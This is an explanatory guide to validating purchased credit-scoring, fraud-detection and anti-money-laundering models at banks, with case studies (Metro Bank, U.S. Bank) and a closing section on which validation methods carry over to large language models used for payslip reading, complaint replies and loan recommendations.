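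Losses can exceed the plan even when borrowers in every score band perform as predicted. The OCC described lenders that mailed credit offers to people within a range of scores. More of the weaker borrowers and fewer of the stronger ones accepted than the lenders had expected, so the lenders ended up with a riskier group than they had priced for. The validator should therefore check how many borrowers are in each band before attributing the excess losses to the score.

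### Segments, challengers and overrides

The validator next repeats the calculations by product and type of customer. Suppose 3,000 of the car loans came through dealers and 7,000 were direct. The score predicted 120 defaults among the dealer loans, but there were 210. The direct loans had 190 defaults, as predicted. All 90 extra defaults therefore came from dealer loans, so the bank can raise the cut-off for those loans and keep it unchanged for the rest.

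Some segments are so far from the score's original purpose that the bank shouldn't use it for them. The OCC gave the example of a lender using a model developed for business loans under $250,000 to score applicants for $1 million loans. If a bank was entering a new market and had no better tool, the OCC accepted an existing score as a temporary "second-best approach". The bank first had to analyse whether the new customers resembled the old ones, then carry out a fuller analysis before using the score or soon afterwards, for example within three months.

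A challenger model, such as another bureau's score or a simple model the bank built from its own records, can show whether another product would have done better on the same loans. The most informative cases are those on which the two models disagree. Suppose the bank had used each model to list the worst 1,000 of 10,000 borrowers for refusal, and 700 borrowers were on both lists. Of the 300 on only the purchased score's list, 36 defaulted, compared with 24 of the 300 on only the challenger's list. Using the purchased score would have avoided 12 more defaults, worth $72,000, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance.

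Overrides are decisions in which staff go against the score. The OCC defined two rates:

- The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank declines.
- The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom it approves.

If the car lender had 10,400 applicants above its cut-off and declined 640, its high-side rate is 6.2%. If it had 3,000 below and approved 240, its low-side rate is 8%. These figures produce the 10,000 loans in the example if every approved applicant borrows. Some banks sent applicants with middling scores to an analyst and then left them out of the count. The OCC considered this inappropriate because those cases show how well the score handles marginal applicants.

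The validator also checks how the low-side overrides turned out. If borrowers with those scores normally default 12% of the time, the bank should expect about 29 defaults among the 240. If only 14 default, the loan officers probably know something that the score misses, such as a large deposit. If 45 default, the bank should stop making these exceptions.

### The applicants the bank turned down

The main weakness of these tests is that they cover only people who got a loan. The car lender turned down 3,400 of its 13,400 applicants and doesn't know whether they would have repaid.

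Testing a score only on approved loans can make a good score look mediocre, because the bad borrowers it helped the bank refuse are missing from the data. Suppose the bank had also used the score to refuse everyone in the bottom band. That would leave 8,000 loans and 180 defaults, and the same score's KS would fall from 42 to 31 and its AUC from 0.76 to 0.71.

Testing only on approved loans makes comparisons with a challenger unfair. The bank used the purchased score to reject people, so the data excludes most of the applicants whom that score ranked worst but still includes many whom the challenger ranked worst. A challenger that wins narrowly on approved loans might lose if the bank could test both models on every applicant.

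Low scorers who did get loans are not typical of low scorers either, since a loan officer had some reason to approve them. The Federal Reserve ran into this problem in its 2007 report, where 17.9% of people in the lowest fifth of scores received new credit in the second half of 2003 and about 16.1% of those accounts went bad. The Federal Reserve thought the share of bad accounts would probably have been higher if lenders had accepted more of this group.

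A bank can get some of the missing repayment data by asking a credit bureau how its rejected applicants performed on similar loans from other lenders. This leaves out applicants whom every lender refused. Another method, reject inference, estimates the missing outcomes statistically. Its simplest form assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with the same score, but the bank doesn't know whether this is true.

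The most direct evidence comes from approving a random sample of applicants below the cut-off. If the bank lends to 200 of them and 12% default, the 24 defaults would cost $144,000, less the interest the others pay. The 24 borrowers may also lose their cars and damage their credit records, so the bank should keep the sample small and close to the cut-off. A bank that does none of this should state in its validation report that the results apply only to the kind of applicant it approves.

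### The Federal Reserve's own score

Few people outside the industry have been able to test credit scores on a national sample. The Federal Reserve did so for its 2007 report because Congress had asked how scores relate to losses and how they affect different groups. Its staff built their own score using fixed rules that imitated industry practice, so readers could see how it worked. They then compared it with two commercial scores.

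The credit bureau TransUnion supplied the June 2003 credit records of 301,536 anonymous people and updated them in December 2004. The Social Security Administration provided details such as race, sex and date of birth, which credit files mostly lack. The staff sorted people into three groups, each with its own scorecard, and used a statistical procedure to choose 19 of the 312 facts about a credit file. They developed the score on the 200,437 people whose files could be scored and whose repayment was clearly good or clearly bad.

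| Group | Share of the development sample | Went bad within 18 months | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean file, three or more accounts | 58.9% | 7.4% | 53.4 |
| Thin file, two or fewer accounts | 9.9% | 34.8% | 72.3 |
| Three or more accounts and a serious blemish | 31.2% | 64.7% | 61.7 |
| Everyone | 100% | 28.0% | 73.0 |

The KS for the whole population is higher than for any single group because it includes separating people with clean files from people with serious blemishes, which is fairly easy. A bank whose applicants nearly all have clean files should expect a lower KS than a vendor reports for the whole population. The car lender's 42 and the Federal Reserve's 73 also cover different people and use different definitions of default, so the gap between them doesn't show that the car lender bought a bad score.

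The 73 is also somewhat inflated, because the staff tested their score on much the same people and period they had used to build it. Better evidence comes from TransUnion's commercial score, which existed before the test period began. Of the people in its lowest three tenths, 78.4% had at least one account go bad, compared with 1.8% in the highest three tenths.

The commercial scores and the Federal Reserve's own score ranked borrowers correctly within every large demographic group, but calibration differed between groups. Among Black borrowers with new accounts, 21.7% went bad on one, compared with the 18.3% that TransUnion's score implied. Recent immigrants did better than their scores implied, with a bad rate more than 25% lower by the stricter measure of new accounts. The Federal Reserve couldn't fully explain these differences because it lacked good data on wealth, employment and education.

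### The housing regulator's tests

The United States has something close to official accreditation for credit scores in one market. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders. For decades, both companies required the same score, Classic FICO. A 2018 law required FHFA to set up a process for validating newer scores. Under the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the companies invite applications, review them, assess each score and then assess its effect on their business.

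In October 2022 FHFA approved two scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* page, both exceeded the thresholds for accuracy, reliability and integrity, but the page gives no test results. In February 2026 a trade group, the Housing Policy Council, published documents it had obtained from the agency. FICO reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had both recommended only FICO 10T, and that almost all of the analysis was redacted. FICO is not a neutral source, and outsiders can't see how large any difference between the two scores was.

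The data that the two companies have since released are more useful to a validator than the approval. They published past VantageScore 4.0 scores in July 2024 and FICO 10T scores on 1 July 2026, the latter for loans acquired from April 2013 to September 2025. FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* describes nearly 50 million loans with all three scores and repayment records. A mortgage lender can now compare the scores on loans like its own without access to the scoring formulas.

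These data have the same gap as a bank's because they include only mortgages that lenders approved and the two companies bought. Lenders had used Classic FICO to select those borrowers, so the comparison probably understates how well Classic FICO ranks applicants in general. FICO warns that this kind of selection and the choice of statistic can both distort results. Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026) compares the two newer scores, but FICO commissioned it.

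Since 9 September 2026, any lender approved by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has been able to use VantageScore 4.0 instead of Classic FICO. The two companies don't yet accept loans scored with FICO 10T, and FHFA has set no date for retiring Classic FICO.

In 2022, FHFA planned to require both new scores on every loan. For now, a lender chooses one score for each loan, which creates a risk that validating each score separately can't address. Every score is too high for some borrowers and too low for others. A lender that always submits the more favourable score will tend to submit scores that are too high, so its loans may default more often than either score predicts. According to FICO, the released documents show that FHFA had serious concerns about this risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adjusted their fees on 30 September to align them across the two scores, but lenders can still choose which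 score to submit.

### Reasons for declined applicants

Even if an opaque score performs well statistically, a bank that uses it must also be able to explain its refusals. Under ECOA and Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific, principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, even if their connection with repayment isn't obvious to the applicant. The official commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the bank can comply without the score's formula as long as it knows which factors mattered most in each case.

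Vendors usually send short reason codes with each score, such as "balances too high relative to limits". Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. But according to the commentary to Regulation B, disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA. If the car lender turned down the applicant who scored 598 mainly because the deposit was too small, a list of problems in the credit file would give the wrong reason.

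The validator can test the codes if the vendor lets her score altered files. Suppose the first code for that applicant is high card balances. She lowers the balances to a typical level and the score rises by 15 points. She then restores them and removes four recent credit applications, which the vendor didn't list, and the score rises by 50. The code is probably wrong, and the bank should ask the vendor to explain before sending more letters. Factors can interact, so she should try this on many files.

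In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained how this duty applies to black-box models. It wrote that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. It added that methods for explaining a complex model after the fact only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) addressed lenders that tick a reason on its sample form even when the reason doesn't fit.

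Both circulars are among the 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew on 12 May 2025. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and gives general reasons, such as reducing the burden of compliance, without singling out either circular as wrong. The duty to give specific reasons in adverse action notices comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it remains in force. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three major changes listed in Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) don't concern these notices.

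### Testing for discrimination

Those amendments did change the law on discrimination. ECOA still forbids lenders to treat people differently because of race, sex, religion and certain other characteristics. Regulation B had also recognised disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification. The bureau removed it, effective 21 July 2026, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most opposed. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

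The change may not last. Two advocacy groups and two firms sued in May, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court has interpreted it, still allows disparate-impact claims, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). A bank that uses one purchased score for both mortgages and car loans therefore has a legal reason to test the score's effect on different groups.

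Secrecy makes part of that testing difficult. In 1997 the OCC accepted an input as justified if it was statistically related to repayment and had an understandable connection with creditworthiness. If the vendor won't name an input, a bank can't judge whether it meets this standard or whether it is a stand-in for race or age. The Federal Reserve checked for stand-ins by rebuilding its score on people of a single race, and the results hardly changed. Scores did change when it removed the effect of age, because the length of a person's credit history partly reflects how old they are. Only the vendor could run such a test on a secret score, but a bank can ask for the result.

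The bank can measure approval and default rates by group without the formula, but it often doesn't know which group a borrower belongs to. Federal law generally prohibits lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications. Validators can estimate race from where people live, but this can hide much of the difference between groups. On the Federal Reserve's 100-point scale, the average gap between Black and non-Hispanic white people on TransUnion's score was 28.4 points when race was taken from Social Security records, but only 15.1 points when it was estimated from the racial make-up of each person's census block.

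Overrides are easier to check, and the law on them hasn't changed. OCC examiners compared low-scoring applicants whom loan officers had approved with applicants from other groups who had similar scores but were refused. If officers make exceptions more readily for one group than for equally qualified people in another, the bank may be discriminating illegally, even if the score is sound.

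## Validating a purchased fraud or money-laundering detection model

A fraud model estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent, and the bank blocks or investigates the payments that score above a threshold. A money-laundering system alerts investigators to suspicious patterns in a customer's transactions, often over weeks. Both are harder to test than a credit score because a bank may never learn which payments were criminal, whereas a lender learns within a year or two which borrowers defaulted.

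### Why the right answers are missing

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a month and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. A model that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is useless here. Validators rely mainly on recall, the share of frauds that the model flags, and precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. If the bank's model flags 5,000 payments and 600 of them are fraudulent, its recall is 60% and its precision is 12%.

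To calculate the recall, the validator has to know about all 1,000 frauds, and she usually doesn't. Cardholders may not notice a false charge until the statement arrives, and they never notice some small ones. She should therefore test on payments at least a few months old. Blocking a payment also prevents the bank from seeing whether it was fraudulent, just as refusing a loan prevents it from seeing whether the borrower would have repaid. The bank can ask the customer, or let through a small random share of flagged payments (perhaps 1 in 100 of those under $50) and count the complaints.

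Criminals also change their methods in response to the model. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraudsters who adapt over months, so that a model gets worse without any obvious sign.

Money laundering, unlike card fraud, has no cardholder to report it, so the nearest thing to an outcome is a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank files with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. As FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) explains, a bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious. These include transactions with no apparent lawful purpose that the bank can't reasonably explain. A SAR therefore records a suspicion, and the customer may be innocent.

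A validator who treats past suspicious activity reports (SARs) as the right answers measures how well the model agrees with the bank's own investigators, who mostly saw cases the previous system had flagged. If that system never flagged laundering through used-car dealers, the records would contain no such cases, and a new model that also missed them could get a perfect score.

### What supervisors ask for

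The US banking agencies addressed these difficulties in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), which they rescinded in April 2026. They wrote that prudent management of an automated monitoring system involved periodically testing its criteria and thresholds and independently validating its method and effectiveness. They acknowledged that validators might lack information about outcomes, and observed that most money-laundering models emphasise "coverage over efficiency", so a bank might accept more false alerts to miss less suspicious activity.

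The agencies largely repeated their 2011 guidance on purchased models. They also let banks make changes that are less material without validating the whole model again, so that banks could respond quickly to new criminal methods.

The statement was never binding, and withdrawing it changed less than it might seem. Lawyers had pointed out in Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* that the Bank Secrecy Act itself requires a reasonably designed monitoring system, and that a regulator could easily find an untested one inadequate. The Act also requires independent testing of a bank's compliance. Many monitoring systems are sets of fixed rules, which the OCC and the other agencies now exclude from their definition of a model, but the Act still applies to them. In October 2026, six months after the withdrawal, the U.S. Treasury announced more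 than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, and FinCEN listed independent testing among the bank's duties.

New York's rule is more specific. Part 504 of the state financial regulator's rules, which Justia reproduces, binds the institutions that the regulator supervises. Where applicable, they must:

- test the monitoring programme from end to end, before and after launch, including data mapping, detection logic, model validation, inputs and outputs
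- identify every source of relevant data and make sure that complete and accurate data reach the system
- document the detection scenarios, with their assumptions and thresholds, and keep checking that they are still relevant
- have a process for selecting vendors, if outside firms supply, install or test any part of the programme

Part 504 sets similar requirements for software that screens payments against sanctions lists. Institutions must also certify that they comply, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance* (2016). Whoever signs the certification therefore has a good reason to ask for the test results. A national bank isn't subject to the rule but could still use it as a test plan.

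### Checking that every payment reaches the model

The validator can run the first test without knowing the vendor's method. The validator counts the payments in the bank's ledger and compares the total with the number the model scored.

Metro Bank, a British lender, didn't do this for more than four years, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it £16.7 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces most of the trouble to one fault in the data feed. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the feed left out the account record because it searched for a different time stamp. The monitoring system then had no match for the account, so it rejected the customer's payments until the record was updated.

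The fault lasted from the system's launch in June 2016 until July 2019 and affected about 166,000 accounts and 46.5 million transactions. Because of this fault and other data problems, Metro failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions, about 6% of its total. Staff found the fault in April 2019 while testing an upgrade to a different system. In 2017 and 2018, less senior employees had tried to escalate the problem of rejected records, but Metro took no substantive action.

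A tester could have found the fault before launch by opening a dummy account and making a payment from it the same day. In December 2020 Metro introduced a daily check that compares the number of records sent with the number received or rejected. But the system had received the payments on the affected accounts before rejecting them, so the totals could have matched even with the fault present. The validator also needs to ask why records were rejected, and to compare the list of accounts in the ledger with the list in the monitoring system. When Metro finally compared the lists, about 238,000 accounts were missing.

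The harm was smaller than one might expect from the number of missed transactions. Metro had already filed 1,403 suspicious activity reports on customers in its review of those transactions. The review led to 153 more, though some came years late.

The fault was in the data the bank sent to the system, so a vendor's validation report would not have revealed it. According to *Metro Bank*, a note on the case by the law firm Hickman & Rose, faulty data feeds were a recurring problem, and the FCA had also criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander within about three years.

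### Replaying old cases and inventing new ones

Next, the validator replays past payments, including known frauds, through the new model. The model shouldn't already have learned from these payments.

It is harder for a bank to keep its test data separate from the training data when the vendor trains on data pooled from many banks. Pooling improves a fraud model because the vendor sees thousands of examples of a fraud that one bank sees ten times a year, and can recognise a device that thieves used at another bank yesterday. But if the bank contributes to the pool, its own past frauds are probably in the training data.

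Hindsight can also distort the replay. Suppose the validator replays a March payment in December, and the model looks up the reputation of the device the customer used. Other banks may have reported that device in April, so the model could catch a fraud it would have missed in March. The vendor can prevent this by restoring the shared device data as it stood in March. If the vendor won't, the bank can run the model on live payments for a few weeks without acting on the scores, and wait for customers to report fraud.

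The vendor's average results may also be a poor guide to how the model performs at one bank. Large card issuers may dominate the vendor's data, while the bank serves mostly farm businesses. Banks also label fraud differently. Some count payments that a customer was tricked into sending, while others count only payments that the customer never authorised. A small bank has too few frauds to measure the model's performance on its own, so it should ask the vendor to leave a group of similar banks out of the training data and report the model's recall on them.

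Invented cases are useful for testing patterns the bank has rarely or never seen. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so launderers may split a large sum into smaller deposits. A validator could create a test customer who deposits $9,500 on eight days in a row. If the system raises an alert, she lowers the amounts, spreads them over two branches and lengthens the gaps until the alerts stop, which shows her roughly where the vendor's hidden limits are.

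These tests show what the system can detect, but not how much real crime it misses. An invented customer also has no history in the vendor's pooled data, which may affect the score. The bank should run the tests in a test environment so that its invented customers don't end up in the vendor's training data.

### Sampling what the model didn't flag

To estimate how much the model misses, someone has to examine payments that it let through. In the example, the model left 995,000 payments unflagged. Suppose investigators check 10,000 of these at random and find 4 frauds. At that rate, the model missed about 400 frauds in total, which gives a recall of 60%.

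The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 4 missed frauds. The 95% interval around that count runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, which scales up to roughly 110 to 1,020 missed frauds in all. Recall could be anywhere from about 37% to 85%. At six minutes a payment, the review takes 1,000 hours.

The investigators will find more frauds if they check payments that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged payments contain 300 of the 400 missed frauds, and the other 975,000 contain 100. The table shows typical results for three ways of using 10,000 checks.

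| Where investigators look | Frauds found | Estimated missed frauds | 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random among all unflagged payments | 4 | About 400 | 37% to 85% |
| 2,000 just below the threshold, 8,000 from the rest | 30 and 1 | About 420 | About 38% to 69% |
| All 10,000 just below the threshold | 150 | 300, assuming none lower down | 64% to 69% |

The mixed sample rules out the most favorable estimates of the model's performance, because 30 frauds in 2,000 checks are firm evidence that it misses at least a couple of hundred. The sample barely limits the worst-case estimate, because one fraud in 8,000 checks is compatible with anything from a handful to nearly 700 in the rest.

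If investigators check only the payments just below the threshold, the estimated range is narrow but excludes the true recall of 60%. This design assumes that almost no fraud gets a low score, but a new kind of fraud that the model hasn't learned to recognise may well score low. The bank should therefore always check some of the lowest-scoring payments. For card fraud, it can also use customer reports, which cost little and don't depend on the score. It has no such second source for money laundering.

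All three ranges also assume that investigators recognise fraud in the payments they check. The validator can test this by having two people independently check some of the same payments.

### U.S. Bank's alert limits

U.S. Bank sampled transactions below its alert thresholds for five years, got alarming results and stopped sampling. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank had used the commercial monitoring system SearchSpace since 2004. The bank ran 22 detection queries and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most, which allowed it to employ fewer investigators. As late as 2012, it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

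A cap on the number of alerts is worse than a badly chosen threshold. If suspicious activity doubles, a fixed threshold produces more alerts, but a cap keeps the number the same, so investigators miss more of the serious cases.

From 2007 the bank's staff examined samples of activity just below the limits. In November 2011 they concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the past year had led to a SAR. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* reports that the rate was regularly above 25%. Either figure means the limits were far too tight. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but in April 2012 the bank ended the tests instead.

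Around 2014 a consultant reviewed 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). Allowing for the small sample, the true share was probably at least 28%. A few dozen checks will reveal the problem when suspicious cases are that common just below a limit.

Another setting blocked all new alerts on an account for 90 days after it produced one. A review of three queries found that this had suppressed about 6,900 productive alerts. A validator could have found the problem in an afternoon by giving a test customer two unrelated suspicious patterns a month apart.

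In 2008, however, the OCC found that the bank hadn't validated SearchSpace in line with the OCC's 2000 bulletin on model validation. Two years later it found that the person who had since validated the system wasn't independent. The system's manager then wrote the validations himself and had a colleague sign that he had read them, assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation". The manager expected that regulators might eventually force the bank to hire outsiders, which he thought would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

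FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million, and the bank's parent agreed to forfeit $528 million in the related criminal case. The bank's later reviews, which covered only part of the period, produced 1,528 late SARs linked to the alert caps. FinCEN also penalised a former bank official, Michael LaFontaine, because both his subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps. The bank's own tests had shown what was wrong, but it had no validator with enough standing to make managers act on the results.

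### Choosing the threshold

In the worked example, the bank could lower the threshold to flag some of the payments that now fall just below it. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring payments in that group include 150 of its 300 frauds.

| Payments flagged | Frauds caught | Recall | Precision | Extra checks per extra fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 600 | 60% | 12% | |
| 10,000 | 750 | 75% | 7.5% | 33 |
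| 25,000 | 900 | 90% | 3.6% | 100 |

If each check costs $6, the first step costs $200 for every extra fraud caught and the second costs $600. With an average loss of $400 per fraud, the bank should take the first step but not the second. It should also allow for the customers it annoys, since 25,000 flags a month would hold up more than 24,000 legitimate payments.

The average can mislead. Suppose the 600 frauds that the model now catches average $150 and the 400 it misses average $775. The overall average is still $400, but the model catches only about 23% of the money stolen, so the second step is worth taking after all. The validator should calculate recall by value as well as by number.

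For money laundering, the bank has no such loss to weigh against the cost of the checks. It can instead lower the threshold in steps and see how many of the new alerts lead to SARs. If one in three does, as could have happened at U.S. Bank, it should keep lowering the threshold. If 500 new alerts produce one SAR, it has a reasonable case for stopping, provided it documents the evidence.

### Comparing the model with the rules it replaced

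A bank can run the purchased model alongside its old rules on the same payments for a few months before switching the rules off. Suppose the old rules catch 500 frauds and the new model catches 600, with 420 in common. The model catches more overall, but it misses 80 frauds that the rules caught. The validator should read those 80 cases. If 50 of them involve new accounts paying overseas recipients, the bank can keep one old rule for such payments.

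The comparison also gives an upper limit on the model's recall without extra sampling. The two systems together found 680 frauds, and the model found 600 of them, so its recall can't be above 88%. It may be much lower, because both systems may have missed other frauds.

Testing a new money-laundering model against past suspicious activity reports (SARs) unfairly favors the old system, because those reports came largely from its own alerts. On those cases, the new model can at best match the old one. A fairer test is to mix alerts that only the new model raised with alerts from the old rules, and have investigators review them without knowing which system produced which.

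### How quickly detection gets worse

Recent experiments suggest that a fraud model can lose much of its value between one validation and the next, though the rate varies a lot. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested models that look for unusual payments on four successive periods. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

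The model in the worked example has an F1 of 0.20. In the experiment, the F1 of a model that nobody updated fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A broader measure of the trade-off between precision and recall dropped by 45% to 49% across the models tested. Fraud also became slightly rarer, falling from 3.49% to 3.13% of payments around the time of the steepest decline. Rarer fraud lowers precision even if the model is no worse at recognising it, but the change seems too small to explain a drop of nearly half. Retraining raised F1 by only 6% to 10% compared with leaving the model alone.

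Another experiment found that the decline depends heavily on the type of model. In *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, Uddin (2026) used a public set of 590,540 card transactions to test models on payments made after those they had learned from. The AUC of a neural network that reads payments in sequence fell from 0.92 to 0.86, while that of a model built from many decision trees fell by only 0.002. A bank that doesn't know which type its vendor uses can't tell from these results how large a decline to expect.

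Neither experiment tested a commercial product that its vendor keeps updating, and fraud in the first was about 30 times as common as in the worked example. A bank therefore can't use these figures to set its own timetable, but it can measure the decline by splitting its replay results by month. If recall is 66% in the first month after the vendor's training data end and 54% in the sixth, the bank needs to ask the vendor how often it retrains the model and whether it will commit to that frequency in the contract.

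## Which validation methods carry over to large language models

A validator can usually check a credit score or a card fraud model against what later happened, but much of the text an LLM produces has no later outcome to check it against. How many of the older methods still work depends on what the bank uses the LLM for.

Suppose a bank rents one frontier LLM and gives it three jobs:

- It reads payslips and returns each applicant's monthly income. A right answer exists, and a clerk can work it out from the payslip.
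- It drafts replies to complaints. Two quite different replies can both be good, so someone has to judge them.
- It reads loan applications and recommends approval or refusal. The borrower later repays or defaults, but the bank also has legal duties to every applicant.

*Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the first two jobs in its survey of possible uses. In lending, it describes systems that collect and summarise information "without serving as the underlying credit-scoring model". The third job goes beyond this.

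### What the bank should validate

Customers and underwriters see the output of an LLM application, which is the LLM together with the prompts, retrieved documents, tools, filters and human checks that the bank puts around it. The bank builds much of this itself and can introduce errors. For example, its prompt might ask the LLM to list an applicant's debts and to write "no debts" if it finds none. If the applicant forgets to upload a page, the underwriter reads "no debts" when the correct answer is "not stated". The developer's tests could not have found this fault, because the bank's prompt caused it.

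One LLM may also serve hundreds of uses in the same bank, and a good result in one is little evidence of good results in the others. An LLM that reads 99% of payslips correctly may still promise refunds the bank doesn't owe. It therefore makes sense to validate the LLM application separately for each use. The OCC (2026) framework for examiners likewise starts from a "clearly defined and documented" purpose.

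Testing each use separately leaves a gap because nobody tests the LLM that all the uses share. Suppose the LLM sometimes reads a loss as a profit when the figure is in brackets, which is how accountants often write losses. The team that handles tax returns finds the fault and adds a warning to its prompt, but the business lending team, which has its own prompt and validator, never hears about it.

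A shared fault also defeats diversification. If a bank has *n* applications whose losses each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, then:

Variance of the average loss = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If losses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), spreading the work over 100 applications cuts the variance to 1% of a single application's. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to about 31%, and adding more applications can never bring it below 30%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that share a foundation model, the general-purpose model on which firms build their applications. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. Their figures are illustrative, so the result shows how the risk behaves but not how large it is.

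A bank can narrow the gap by keeping one record for the shared LLM that lists every application built on it and every fault any team has found. The bank can't do much about the same fault affecting other banks on the same day. Only the developer, a supervisor or a joint body could look for faults that affect several banks at once.

### The verdicts

In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to fit generative AI into the 2011 guidance test by test. The seven authors work at Wells Fargo, though the views are their own. They propose tests but report no results from running them, so the paper shows that a bank could organise the work this way but doesn't establish how many errors the tests would catch.

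The table gives a verdict on eight methods that validators use on scores and fraud models.

| Method | Does it transfer to an LLM? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | With changes | The developer describes the LLM, but the bank writes the prompt and supplies the documents |
| Review of theory | Fails for the LLM; works for the bank's own design | No theory links a fact in the input to the answer |
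| Outcomes analysis | Intact for payslips; with changes for the other two uses | Most text has no later event to compare it with |
| Challenger models | With changes | Good answers can differ, and LLMs can share errors |
| Sensitivity tests | With changes | Text has no small, even steps, and outputs vary between runs |
| Segment analysis | Intact | An average hides weak groups in text just as it does in loans |
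| Limits on use | Intact, but harder to enforce | The LLM will attempt almost any task |
| Human override | With changes; fails if an agent's action is irreversible | Staff may approve fluent text without checking it |

### Documents and theory

Developers' system cards rarely cover a banking use, but the validator can also consult her own colleagues, a source she lacks for a purchased score. They wrote the prompt and chose the documents, so she can read both and ask for their reasons. Bhattacharyya et al. would have the bank's staff justify the choice of LLM, the wording of the prompt and the settings that control how randomly the LLM picks its words. They would also check that the bank's documents fit within the LLM's limit on input length.

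The other source is published research. Many researchers test the popular LLMs, whereas few outsiders can test a secret credit score. A validator can use this research to learn about weaknesses the developer plays down, though it often covers a version the developer has since replaced.

Review of a model's theory largely doesn't carry over to LLMs. A validator can ask why a scorecard marks borrowers down for recent credit applications and judge whether the answer makes sense. An LLM has billions of internal weights, and no one can identify which of them determine how a second mortgage affects a loan recommendation. Existing methods can estimate how much each word in the input influenced the output, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider them costly and of limited use, because the meaning of a loan file depends on more than single words. They suggest tracing each fact in an answer to its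 source, which helps to check that answer but doesn't explain how the LLM behaves in general.

An LLM asked to explain its answer will produce a plausible reason, but that reason is itself generated text and may not match what drove the answer. This is also a legal problem for loan recommendations, because the bank must give refused applicants accurate reasons. The validator can test the LLM's stated reasons by altering loan files, as she would test a credit score's reason codes.

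Validators can still review the bank's own design. Suppose an applicant earns $2,400 every two weeks, which is $62,400 a year or $5,200 a month. An LLM that calculates monthly income by doubling the payslip figure returns $4,800. A validator can see from the design that the bank has asked the LLM to do arithmetic, and can recommend that the LLM extract only the amount and pay frequency and that ordinary software do the calculation. Mao and colleagues regard this separation as a mark of the strongest designs.

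Because theory provides so little evidence, most of it has to come from behavioural validation, in which the validator runs the application on chosen cases and judges the outputs without access to the LLM's internals.

### Outcomes and challengers

Outcomes analysis works as well for a language model that reads payslips as it does for a credit score, and it gives results sooner. A clerk records the correct income for a set of payslips, and the validator counts the model's errors the same week instead of waiting two years to see which borrowers default.

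A reply to a complaint has no definitive later outcome to check it against. The customer might write again, but one who stays silent may be satisfied or may have given up. The validator therefore has to judge the reply against criteria set in advance. If a customer complains of paying a $35 overdraft fee twice, she might require that the reply address the duplicate charge, state the right refund and promise nothing the bank can't deliver. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a reply meets the criteria, and the test design has to account for that.

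Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe an automated check for invented facts that doesn't require a known correct answer. It runs the same prompt several times and flags answers that contradict each other. This can catch an LLM that is guessing but misses mistakes the model makes every time, such as reading a bracketed loss as a profit, so they add that people must still check a sample.

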